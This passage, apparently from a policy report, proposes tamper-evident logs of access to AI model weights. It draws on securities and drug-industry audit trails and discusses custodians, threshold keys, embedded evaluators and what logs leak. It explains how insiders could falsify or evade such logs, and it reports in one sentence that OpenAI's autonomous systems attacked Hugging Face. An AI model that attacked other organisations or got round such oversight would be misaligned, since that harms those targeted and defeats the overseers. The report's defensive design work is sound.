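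In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges to plan a Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), and it approved their plan in 2016. The exchanges declared the CAT complete in July 2024, twelve years after the rule. At that pace, if a government ordered an industry-wide log of access to weights in 2027, it would not be complete until 2039.

Before the CAT, regulators mostly asked brokers for trading data through a system called electronic blue sheets, which covers only completed trades. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that investigators need orders, changes and cancellations to detect spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others about demand and then cancels them. Similarly, an access log that leaves out refused requests would miss someone trying one checkpoint after another.

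The CAT follows an order from start to finish by matching identifiers. Suppose an investor places an order with one broker, which passes it to a second, which sends it to an exchange. Each firm reports its own part, including the identifiers it shares with the firms on either side. The central system joins the reports and gives the whole sequence one number. These links help regulators follow an order but, unlike a hash chain, don't reveal whether someone edited a report later.

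When the SEC approved the plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), it expected about 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day, more than ten times the estimate. Costs also grew, though less steeply, from the SEC's estimate of $55.8 million a year to over $248 million in the first budget for 2025. After cuts, the budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

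If there were as many events in 2025 as in 2024, that $248 million is roughly $1.60 per million events. At that rate, logging one access to weights every second, or 31.5 million a year, would cost about $50 a year. Fixed costs make the real figure much higher for a small log, but an AI company can't plausibly cite volume as a reason to leave events out.

Accurate clocks matter more to an access log than the amount of data it records. The SEC's latest proposal would require firms to keep most clocks that time trading within 50 milliseconds of federal standards, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would have to check these clocks before the market opens and during the day, and keep the results for three years. Clocks used only for manual orders could be off by up to a second. If the clocks in an AI company's key service and storage system differ by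 two minutes, a reviewer may not be able to tell which key release led to which read.

### Whose names the audit trail should hold

The original plan for the CAT included investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. Critics objected to giving the government access to a database of what millions of people buy and sell, and to the damage a hacker could do with it. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) quotes Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, calling the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC's own lapse with sensitive data added to the pressure.

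The SEC relaxed its requirement to collect investors' personal details in stages. In 2020 it let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it also let them leave out the names, addresses and birth years of Americans. A January 2026 order made both changes permanent, extended them to foreign investors and companies, and let the exchanges delete the personal details they had already collected.

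Regulators can still follow one customer across brokers, because the CAT gives each customer a code. They must ask a broker separately for the name behind a code, which takes investigators some extra time, but the pattern of trades is enough for most surveillance. A similar arrangement could let an outside reviewer see that one account had read forty checkpoints without learning whose account it was, provided the reviewer could get the name when it mattered.

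### The fight over who pays

The lawsuits that have come closest to ending the CAT concern money and legal authority more than data quality. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that divided the cost among exchanges and brokers and let exchanges pass their share on to their member brokers. The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, sued. According to the appeals court's opinion (Eleventh Circuit, 2025), they argued that the whole system was unlawful and that the SEC hadn't justified letting exchanges pass on all their costs.

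On 25 July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit struck down the funding plan as arbitrary and capricious, meaning that the SEC's reasoning was inadequate. The ruling left the CAT itself intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* reports that the judges also thought the SEC had relied on outdated analysis. The court delayed the ruling's effect for 60 days.

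The SEC then cut requirements to save money. In February 2026 it refused Citadel Securities' request to immediately stop the CAT's operators from spending money collected under the old plan (Corso, *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending*, 2026). In March it approved a new plan that splits fees evenly among the exchanges, the buyers' brokers and the sellers' brokers. Brokers will receive no bills under it after March 2028. The same two opponents went back to court eight days later, and SIFMA, the brokers' main trade group, supported them in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026).

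On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail. It would repeal Rule 613, have exchanges and brokers report directly to the SEC or a body it designates, and ask Congress for funding. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in August that the transition was unlikely to be complete before late 2027, according to FTF News.

Brokers have good reason to complain about the present arrangement, because they pay much of the cost but only the exchanges and FINRA vote on how to run the system. FINRA has also complained that four groups of affiliated exchanges hold 21 of the 27 votes. Direct control by the SEC would make one body answerable for both the cost and the data. It would also make the CAT depend on Congress approving the money each year, a serious weakness for a record that is supposed to have no gaps. Anyone who sets up an outside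 custodian for access logs should secure funding several years in advance and ensure that the company can't withdraw it.

### Whether the rules reduced misconduct

Compulsory audit trails clearly help investigators prove misconduct. The evidence that they prevent it is much thinner.

Regulators have mainly described how they use CAT data. SEC commissioner Lizarraga (2023), in *Statement on Order Approving CAT Revised Funding Model*, said that the CAT already informed rulemaking and helped staff analyse market trends. Commissioner Uyeda (2023), in *Statement on Consolidated Audit Trail Revised Funding Model*, said that it could help identify manipulation and front running, in which a broker trades ahead of a customer's order. Neither gave a figure for any fall in misconduct. In April 2026, almost fourteen years after adopting the rule, the SEC was asking the public whether the CAT was necessary.

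Research on market surveillance in general is a little more encouraging. In a 2015 comparison of 22 stock exchanges, the economists Michael Aitken, Douglas Cumming and Feng Zhan found that exchanges with more detailed rules and closer surveillance had fewer suspected cases of insider trading, but larger profits per case. Surveillance may deter casual offenders more than determined ones. That would be a mixed result for model weights, because a single determined thief could be enough to compromise them.

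Drug making has no obvious baseline for judging whether compulsory audit trails reduced fraud. The FDA doesn't know how many laboratories deleted failing tests before Part 11 took effect in 1997, and inspectors have since become better at looking for deletions, so a rise in warning letters could mean more fraud or better detection. IntuitionLabs still describes data integrity as the top focus of inspections in 2026. Part 11 has evidently not solved the problem in nearly three decades, though laboratories might have behaved worse without it.

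### Applying the rules to model weights

Drug and securities regulators can compel a company to open its records, and they can compare those records with something the company doesn't fully control. An overseer of model weights usually can't do either.

| | Drug making | Securities trading | Access to model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect | FDA and European inspectors | SEC, FINRA and the exchanges | In most places, only people the company lets in |
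| What they can compare with the log | Samples of the drug, raw materials, waste | Reports from the other firms that handled the order | The company's other logs, and a cloud provider's records if it rents machines |
| What happens if the record is false | Blocked imports, recalls, prosecution | Fines, bans, prosecution | Depends mostly on the company's contracts and promises |

The hardest gap to fix is the lack of independent evidence for checking AI access logs. In securities trading, a missing trade tends to show up because another firm reported its side of it. In drug making, testing a weak tablet can expose a false report. But when an employee copies a model checkpoint inside the company, no second party reports it, and testing the weights would reveal nothing because copying leaves the original unchanged.

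An AI company can create a partial substitute by comparing counts from systems that different people run. If the storage system's counters show that 41 terabytes of weights left it in a day and the access log shows only 40, someone has to account for the missing terabyte, which is enough for a whole model. The reviewer should get the counters directly from the storage team or the cloud provider, because a security team that had edited the log could edit the totals too. This method would miss a thief who read a few gigabytes a day if the two systems normally disagreed by more than that.

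Companies could adopt several other practices without waiting for a law. The Sun Pharmaceutical letter is a good reason to treat a disabled audit trail as a serious incident even when nothing else looks wrong. Under the FDA's 2018 guidance, drug makers are supposed to review changes to critical data before they approve the record. An AI company could likewise review every access to a checkpoint before it releases the model. Staff would then have a deadline for reading the log, and management could not launch the model until they had read it, however badly it wanted to. Some reviewers would no doubt sign in a hurry, as some quality departments have, so the log should also record who did the review and how long it took.

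## Who keeps the log and who may demand to see it

FDA inspectors can enter a drug factory and copy its records even if management objects. At an AI company, management usually decides who keeps the access log and who reads it. If the security team does both jobs, the people best placed to falsify the log are also the ones who vouch for it. That team is still the obvious choice, because it built the log and needs it every day.

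### Four powers over the log

Someone has to write the entries, hold the key that signs each tree head, store the copies and read the contents. Suppose four people hold one power each, and one of them is dishonest:

- The writer could omit Ben's copy or enter it under Ana's name, but couldn't change the entry later.
- The key holder could sign a false log, though it would fool only readers who didn't check for witnesses' signatures. The key holder could also stop signing, which would halt the log.
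- The person storing the only copy could delete it or restore an old version. Readers with later tree heads would notice but couldn't recover the entries.
- The reader could change nothing, but could leak the contents or find out who was under investigation, as Hanssen did in the FBI's case files.

A security team with all four powers over the log can omit entries, rewrite any entry not yet covered by a tree head that an outsider holds, and see what reviewers have been looking up. The company has to keep the power to write entries because they come from its machines. The other three powers can move to outsiders, and storage is the most urgent to move. Once an outsider has a full copy of the log, a stolen signing key does much less harm and nobody inside the company can destroy the evidence. The company can still keep its own copy for daily use.

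Each search of the log should create an entry in a second log that the searcher can't alter. The entry should show who ran the search and what they looked for.

### Threshold keys

A threshold key is split into shares so that a set number of holders must cooperate to use it. The classic method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses points on a line. Suppose the key is 7. The company picks a random slope, such as 3, which gives the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and hands out three points on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can work out the slope, (13 − 10) / (2 − 1) = 3, and follow the line back to *x* = 0, where *y* is 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross *x* = 0 at any value. To require three holders, the company uses a parabola instead of a line.

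Real systems use very large numbers and keep only remainders after division by a large prime. In a threshold signature scheme, each holder computes part of a signature, so nobody reassembles the key. The holders can also generate their shares jointly, which matters here because a company that created the whole key and then split it could have kept a copy.

Who holds the shares of the signing key matters more than the mathematics. If the security team, internal audit and an outside auditor hold one share each, and any two can sign, management can order the first two to sign without the outside auditor. A better arrangement is to have four shares, two inside the company and two outside, and require three to sign. Neither side can then sign alone, and signing can continue if any one holder is offline.

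A key-share holder that signs whatever it receives adds no protection, so each outside holder should first check that the new log extends the old one, as a witness does. Witnesses' separate signatures also show who took part, which a threshold signature normally doesn't. Witnesses are therefore probably the better choice for tree heads.

Threshold keys are more useful for controlling who reads the log. The company can encrypt each entry before sending it to the custodian, and split the decryption key between the custodian, the chair of a board committee and the head of security, so that any two of them can open the log. The custodian then can't read the log alone, but can read it with the chair even if management objects. If the hash tree covers the encrypted entries, the custodian can recompute the root and check that it holds every entry without reading any of them.

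### Live replication

If the company sends the custodian a copy every midnight, anyone who wants to change the record of Ben's 14:00 download has ten hours to do it. With live replication, the logging system sends each entry immediately. The key service can also wait for the custodian's receipt before it releases the data key, so that the record of Ben's request leaves the company before Ben can read any of the weights.

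If every access required a receipt, a broken connection would delay serving machines. A company could instead require receipts for people and unusual jobs, but let approved serving machines continue for, say, 15 minutes while their log entries wait in a queue. An intruder might cut the connection on purpose, so a longer interruption should alert the board's contact as well as the security team.

The custodian's system should accept new entries and give the company no way to delete old ones.

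### Seven possible custodians

| Custodian | Independence from management | Relevant skill | Who pays | Risk as a target | If the company ends the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | None | Knows the systems best | Company | Already a target | Management keeps the log |
| Internal audit | Some, if it reports to the board | Good on controls, weaker on AI | Company | Adds little | Management can shrink the team unless the board objects |
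| Board committee's adviser | Good, if the committee does the hiring | Depends on the choice | Company, on the committee's orders | Moderate | The committee can hire a replacement |
| Cloud provider | Mixed, as it may own shares | High | Company | Large but well defended | The data normally goes when the account closes |
| Outside auditor | Fair, since it wants to keep the client | Good at preserving evidence | Company | Holds many clients' secrets | Normally keeps its working papers for years |
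| Embedded evaluator | Fair, but it needs the company's goodwill | High on models, less so on access records | Varies | Often small | Access can end the same day |
| Public body | High | Varies | Taxpayers | Attractive to foreign states | The company can't end it if a law requires it |

Internal auditors check an organisation's controls and report to its board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) say internal auditors should cover subjects including access controls, logging and the protection of weights. They expect ordinary IT audit skills to transfer well to this work, and its findings to stay accurate longer than results from testing a model's behaviour. They also found little evidence that outside checks of AI companies currently cover organisational controls as a whole.

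A company can staff its audit team with employees, with outsiders, or with a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues prefer the mixed arrangement because the executive can handle the most sensitive records while the specialists add credibility. This arrangement is a good way to have the log read regularly, but the audit team is a poor choice to hold the only independent copy because management usually has a say in the team's budget and careers.

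Cloud providers have the skill and the machines to keep the log. But Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, so each would lose money if a log revealed an embarrassing theft from the lab it invested in.

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside an AI company. They understand models better than most auditors, but they belong to small organisations that have something worth stealing. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys for public models in March and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. The second incident would have been much more worrying if METR had also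 held a record of who can access Anthropic's weights.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The second point matters more for a log, because a custodian who is friendly with the company but holds a copy it can't recall is more useful than a strict one who loses access for asking difficult questions.

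Who pays them is a problem for nearly all outside reviewers. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic admitted when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Public bodies avoid this problem, and some have the skills. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025. But governments lose data too. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken personnel-vetting records on 21.5 million people from its Office of Personnel Management.

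No single custodian can do every job well, so a sensible arrangement would use several. An outside auditor chosen by the board would store the encrypted copy, and internal audit and the board's adviser would read it regularly. A regulator could demand it directly from the auditor, much as the SEC could once demand a broker's records from an outside party. The company should pay the auditor in advance and give up any right to order a deletion. If the company ends the contract, the auditor should have to notify the board and the witnesses, and keep the existing entries for a fixed period.

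### What directors can demand

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a director examine a company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's role. If the company refuses, the director can sue, and the company must then prove that the purpose is improper. Delaware judges have generally treated this right as very broad, though a board can withhold material from a director whose interests openly conflict with the company's. Shareholders can demand much less, and since a 2025 amendment they have mostly been limited to formal papers such as minutes and annual accounts.

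A right to examine records doesn't oblige anyone to create them. A director who asks for "the access log" may receive a two-page summary from the security team. The board should therefore pass a resolution that names the log, gives each director access to the custodian's copy and sets a deadline for answering requests. The resolution would also avoid an argument about whether billions of machine-written entries count as "books and records".

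Delaware directors also have to make a good-faith effort to stay informed about the company's main risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let a lawsuit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Securing model weights may be as central to an AI company as food safety is to an ice-cream maker, but this argument is untested. If it succeeds, directors could face a greater risk of liability for never asking for a log than for misreading one.

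The Long-Term Benefit Trust also oversees Anthropic. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The trust can require an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports. Those reports cover security controls such as two-party approval, so an auditor could reasonably ask for the supporting log entries. But this power applies to the reports and doesn't require Anthropic to keep a log.

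### What AI laws require

None of the main AI laws expressly requires a company to keep a tamper-evident log of access to its weights. The closest text is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security measures for unreleased models include:

- a register of every device and location that stores the weights
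- access controls and monitoring on those devices
- an alert when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device.

Monitoring normally leaves a record, but signatories can choose other measures that achieve the same goals. The Code also does not require them to link the entries or give a copy to an outsider. Gomez and colleagues point out that the Code does require signatories to make someone responsible for checking their risk controls and reporting the results to the board. A company could meet that commitment partly by having internal audit review the access log.

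The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires adequate security for the most capable models, so the Commission could ask for access records when it examines a company's security. It can also fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers, but a company that keeps no log could truthfully reply that it has none.

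American state laws rely more on publication. California makes large developers publish how they manage serious risks, including how they secure unreleased weights. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both California's law and the EU Code. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which may prove more useful than publication. Without seeing a record of who has read the weights, an auditor would struggle to confirm that only approved staff can read them. If auditors refuse to sign off without such a record, companies will have to keep one even though the law doesn't mention it.

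### Embedded evaluators in late 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access like that of an employee.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. A Ukrainian-language account by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can publicly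 describe the redactions and say whether it finds them justified.

Anthropic itself decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and say how much they rested on redacted evidence.

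Under older and stricter terms, Anthropic could veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it required no redactions. The reviewers, who were METR researchers, had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. As evaluators see more, companies will probably want to remove more. A reviewer of access logs should therefore agree with the company in advance on a few facts that it can't redact, such as the number of unapproved reads.

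OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research studies whether models work covertly against their developers, the nonprofit Transluce studies how models behave, and Goodfire analyses their internal workings. The terms of the agreements differ.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz (2026) describes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and welcomes the programme but considers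 it short of the original promise.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI approves its embedded staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, but its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where it can also take disputes. The same arrangement would suit an access log, since directors would see the whole log even if the public saw only part of it.

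In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that assessors' access was far too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read internal messages on Slack. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards exist yet for this work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security hole, but the company shouldn't have the same time to alter a log.

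Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly said that its evaluators can see records of who accessed its weights. OpenAI's list of what evaluators can see includes model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The monitoring records promised to METR concern a model's misbehaviour during one training run. METR has broader access at Anthropic, but whether that includes access logs may depend on whether Anthropic's own risk teams can see them. METR should ask about the logs if it has not already done so.

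The log should also record access by evaluators. When an evaluator tests an unreleased checkpoint, the entry should show that an outsider made the request and which agreement allowed it.

### Letting outsiders read the log without letting them in

Security staff can fairly object that every outside reader gives another way in to attackers, who can steal the reader's account or bribe the reader's colleagues. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined this problem for outside model evaluators through three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They identified seven kinds of risk: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of a model, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. The project came from the Royal United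 Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google.

Only the last three apply directly to someone who reads a log, because a log contains no weights to steal or alter. A thief could still learn from the log which administrator to approach. But a company that lets evaluators test unreleased checkpoints has already accepted a larger risk than a well-protected copy of its log would create.

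Hurel and colleagues recommend familiar precautions, such as giving each person only the access they need, and only for a limited time. A company could apply these precautions to an access log in three ways.

With a read-only replica, the reader reads the custodian's copy of the log and needs no account on the company's network. Someone who steals the reader's password can therefore see log entries but can't use it to reach the weights. This arrangement suits a director or auditor who reads the log often.

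A supervised room gives more protection against leaks. The reader visits the company, leaves their phone outside and reads the log on a machine with no internet connection. Gomez and colleagues list such clean rooms as an option for auditors, along with limits on how long and how fast an auditor can read. But the company controls the machine and could display a false log on it, so the reader should bring the latest root with the witnesses' signatures and check the entries against it with software the company didn't write.

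With fixed queries, the reader sees only answers to questions agreed in advance. For example, a reviewer might ask each month:

1. How many accounts read each unreleased checkpoint?
2. How many of those reads lacked a second person's approval?
3. How many bytes of weights went to machines outside the approved set?

The custodian should run these queries on its full copy, because a company that runs them itself can leave entries out. A thief can learn very little from a count, so this is the easiest arrangement for a cautious security team to accept. But the queries find only what someone thought to look for, and an insider who knows them can try to avoid appearing in the results. Reviewers should therefore be able to add queries without telling the security team first.

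## What the log itself gives away

The log entries contain no weights, but someone who reads them in full learns a great deal about the company, unlike a reviewer who receives only counts.

Model names are the most obvious information an access log can leak. File paths and job names often include codenames, and their dates show how far a project has progressed. When OpenAI accidentally exposed one internal deployment identifier, eWeek's *OpenAI Accidentally Leaks GPT-5.4 (And We Tested It)* interpreted part of it as an unreleased model's name and suggested that other parts stood for a test group, a type of hardware and a build number. Some of those interpretations may be wrong, but an access log would contain thousands of such strings for a reader to compare. A model's existence can itself be news, as when Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’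 in capabilities*, reported on one that a data leak had revealed.

The destination field shows which data centres hold weights. The approval field is probably more dangerous, because anyone planning to bribe or threaten an employee could use it to identify the few people who can authorise a copy. The timestamps also show which of them tend to do so alone at night.

### Inferring a model's size from its checkpoints

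Even with every name removed, a log still contains byte counts, which can be used to estimate a model's size. VAST Data, which sells storage for large AI clusters, can see the data that reaches its storage but not what its customers' processors are doing. In *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, Lockwood (2025) used only that data to sort more than 85,000 checkpoints into 40 training runs and estimate the size of each model. The models ranged from 45 billion to over a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).

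The estimate works because training software saves a predictable number of bytes per parameter. *TierCheck* (2026) counts 2 bytes for a 16-bit working copy of each parameter, plus 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages that the training method needs. The total of 14 is the figure Lockwood used.

One of the 40 runs trained a model of about 800 billion parameters and sent a checkpoint to storage every 40 minutes, typically taking 3.6 minutes. At 14 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint would be 11.2 terabytes. Suppose a reader sees only these writes, with no names attached:

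1. Dividing 11.2 terabytes by 14 bytes gives 800 billion parameters.
2. The regular spacing, 36 writes a day, marks a training run. A long gap suggests a breakdown, and the last write shows roughly when training ended.
3. Dividing 11.2 terabytes by 3.6 minutes gives about 52 gigabytes a second, the speed at which the checkpoints reach shared storage.
4. Some weeks later, many machines begin to load a 1.6-terabyte file. At 2 bytes per parameter, that is also 800 billion, so the company is probably preparing to release the model.

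Lockwood puts the error in such estimates at around 15%, because training software varies. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes software that saves only 12 bytes per parameter. Its checkpoint for a model of 166.7 billion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, so a reader who assumed 14 bytes per parameter would estimate only 143 billion. At the high end, a benchmark table from OpenSFS (2026) allows 18 terabytes for a trillion parameters, or 18 bytes each. The 11.2-terabyte writes could therefore come from a model with anywhere from about 620 billion to 930 billion parameters, but the later 1.6-terabyte load points to 800 billion. The reader still wouldn't know how many parameters the model uses for each token, which in the Olmo model is only 8.4 billion.

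The time between checkpoints can also be used to estimate the number of accelerators, because larger clusters break down more often and so need more frequent checkpoints. MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, suggests about 20 checkpoints between expected failures. That means one every 9.3 minutes for 16,000 accelerators, or every 1.5 minutes for 100,000. By this rule, a 40-minute interval implies fewer than 4,000 accelerators, which is probably much too low for such a large model. Judging by Lockwood's data, companies save most checkpoints on drives inside the training machines and copy only some to shared storage. An access log that also covered the local drives would be more complete, but it would reveal the size of the cluster more accurately.

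Training software such as *LayerCheck* (Sun and Huang, 2026) would blur these patterns. It saves different layers of a model at different times, which spreads out the writes and reduces the total checkpoint size by a factor of up to 22.6. But it is meant to save time and storage, and a company is unlikely to change how it trains models just to protect a log when hiding the byte counts from most readers is easier.

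### Host names in Certificate Transparency

Public logs of website certificates show how much a well-meant log can disclose. Each certificate lists the host names it covers, including those of machines that only employees use. Chrome began requiring new certificates to be logged in April 2018 (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018, *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*).

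Roberts and Levin (2019), in *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent*, searched the host names for things their owners probably hadn't meant to publish. They found:

- a certificate naming Samsung televisions that the broadcaster Discovery obtained eight months before releasing its app for them
- 5,861 email addresses in the host names of an IBM database service, 2,646 of them at IBM itself
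- what appeared to be the names of 34 internal Google projects, with the number of host names for each
- the growth of several websites, from the dates on which each new user received a certificate.

The same thing happened to OpenAI. A Reddit user noticed certificates for search.chatgpt.com before the company had announced a search product, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT's alternative to Google Search might arrive on May 9*. The rumoured date of May 9 was wrong, but OpenAI launched a search product later that year.

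Website owners and certificate authorities tried several ways to hide the names. The simplest is a wildcard certificate for "*.example.com", which covers topsecret.example.com without naming it. It hides only the leftmost part of the name, and the rules forbid it for some kinds of certificate. A draft by Stradling and Messeri (2017) also proposed logging an authority's own certificate instead of every certificate it issued, if the authority could issue only within one company's domain. Their third option replaced the private parts of a name with hashes.

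An earlier idea was to replace the hidden part with a question mark. Entrust's *Certificate Transparency Deployment in 2017* (2016) notes, however, that Google's plan for the most strictly checked certificates did not permit redaction. Messeri's *Name Redaction & RFC6962-bis* reported that the standards group had tried question marks, hashes and salted hashes without reaching agreement, and that browser makers and certificate authorities were unhappy. Stradling and Messeri's draft expired in July 2017.

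Hall (2017) wrote in *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction* that work on redaction had stalled over how a domain's owner could tell whether a redacted certificate was genuine. Hall, who worked for Entrust, wanted to revive the work with several other certificate authorities. One participant in the discussion replied that accountability was paramount, because one authority's actions can endanger organisations that have no dealings with it.

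An AI company can avoid much of this trouble by giving models and machines meaningless names before it starts the log. Nobody can remove a revealing name from an append-only log later without breaking its hashes, and readers may already have copied the name.

### Why a plain hash doesn't hide a name

Replacing Ben's employee number with its hash doesn't hide it. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but if the company has 5,000 staff, a reader can hash all 5,000 employee numbers and see which result matches the entry. A laptop can do this in a fraction of a second. Manger (2016) raised this objection to hashed host names, pointing out that anyone could recover an eight-digit customer number within seconds by computing 100 million hashes.

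Most fields in an access log are just as easy to guess, because there are a limited number of checkpoints, machines and minutes in a day. A plain hash of the same value is also always the same, so a reader can count how often one person appears before working out who it is.

A commitment solves both problems by adding a long random number, called a salt, to the value before hashing it:

*c = H(r, v)*

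Here *v* is the value, *r* is the salt and *c* is the commitment that goes into the log. With a 256-bit salt, a reader who guesses Ben's number can't confirm it without also guessing the salt. Each field of each entry needs a fresh salt so that two entries about Ben look unrelated.

Suppose a reviewer wants to know who made the 14:00 copy:

1. The custodian sends the reviewer Ben's employee number and the salt for that field, along with the entry's other commitments and an inclusion proof.
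2. The reviewer hashes the number and salt together, and checks that the result matches the commitment in the actor field.
3. The reviewer hashes the whole entry, still mostly closed, and follows the inclusion proof up to the signed root.

The company can't pass off Ana's number as the answer, because it would have to find a second salt that gives the same hash. The reviewer learns nothing about the entry's other fields, or about any other entry.

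A company can avoid storing a salt for every field by using a message authentication code to compute each salt from one secret key, the entry's number and the field's name. Opening one field still reveals only that field's salt. But anyone who stole the key could compute every salt and go back to guessing the fields' contents.

The company must not be the only party with the salts. If it claims to have lost the salts for a week it wants to hide, the log will still pass every check, but reviewers won't be able to read that week's entries. The custodian should therefore receive the values and salts with the entries, encrypted if necessary. Reviewers should also choose which entries to open, because a commitment to a false value looks exactly like a commitment to a true one.

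Sigsum's public logs come close to this arrangement. According to Möller, each entry is 128 bytes and contains a hash of the data, a hash of the signer's public key and a signature. Möller lists shell access (typing commands directly on a machine) and emergency access among the possible uses. A company using Sigsum this way would need to add the salt itself, and a reader could still tell which entries were signed with the same key.

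### Simpler ways to blur the record

Other methods hide less but are easier to run. Each one makes some kind of misconduct harder to see.

| Method | What it hides | What a reviewer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms that change every month | Who acted | A thief who reads a little of the model each month |
| Times rounded to the hour | Working hours and checkpoint spacing | Whether approval came before or after the copy |
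| Rounded file sizes | The size of the model | Small partial reads |
| Entries of equal length | What kind of event took place | Nothing, if the reviewer can open the entry |
| Dummy entries and fixed publication times | How busy the company is | A real access disguised as a dummy; anything recent |
| Encryption of individual fields | Whatever is in those fields | Everything in them, if the key holder refuses to help |

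Rounded times can hide a serious breach. If Carla approved Ben's 14:00 copy at 14:20, after he had started it, both events would appear as 14:00. The key service could avoid this by adding a yes-or-no field for whether approval came first.

Making every entry the same length is the easiest of these methods. Kao (2026) points out in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that a record's length can reveal its contents, for instance when a hospital's larger records contain scans. Kao's format gives every event the same number of fixed-size fields. But the basic version hashes each field without a salt, so short values would remain easy to guess.

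A company could add enough dummy entries to make the log grow by exactly 1,000 entries an hour, so that witnesses couldn't tell a launch week from a holiday. Someone independent would then have to open a sample of the dummies, because management could otherwise disguise the entry for Ben's copy as a dummy.

### Questions answered inside sealed hardware

A company can also keep the log private and let a reviewer question a program that reads it. The program runs on attested hardware, so both sides can check which software is running. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built a version in which a language model inspects private files and may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron tested it on the published code of 21 computer science papers, asking questions such as whether the code implemented the system the paper described.

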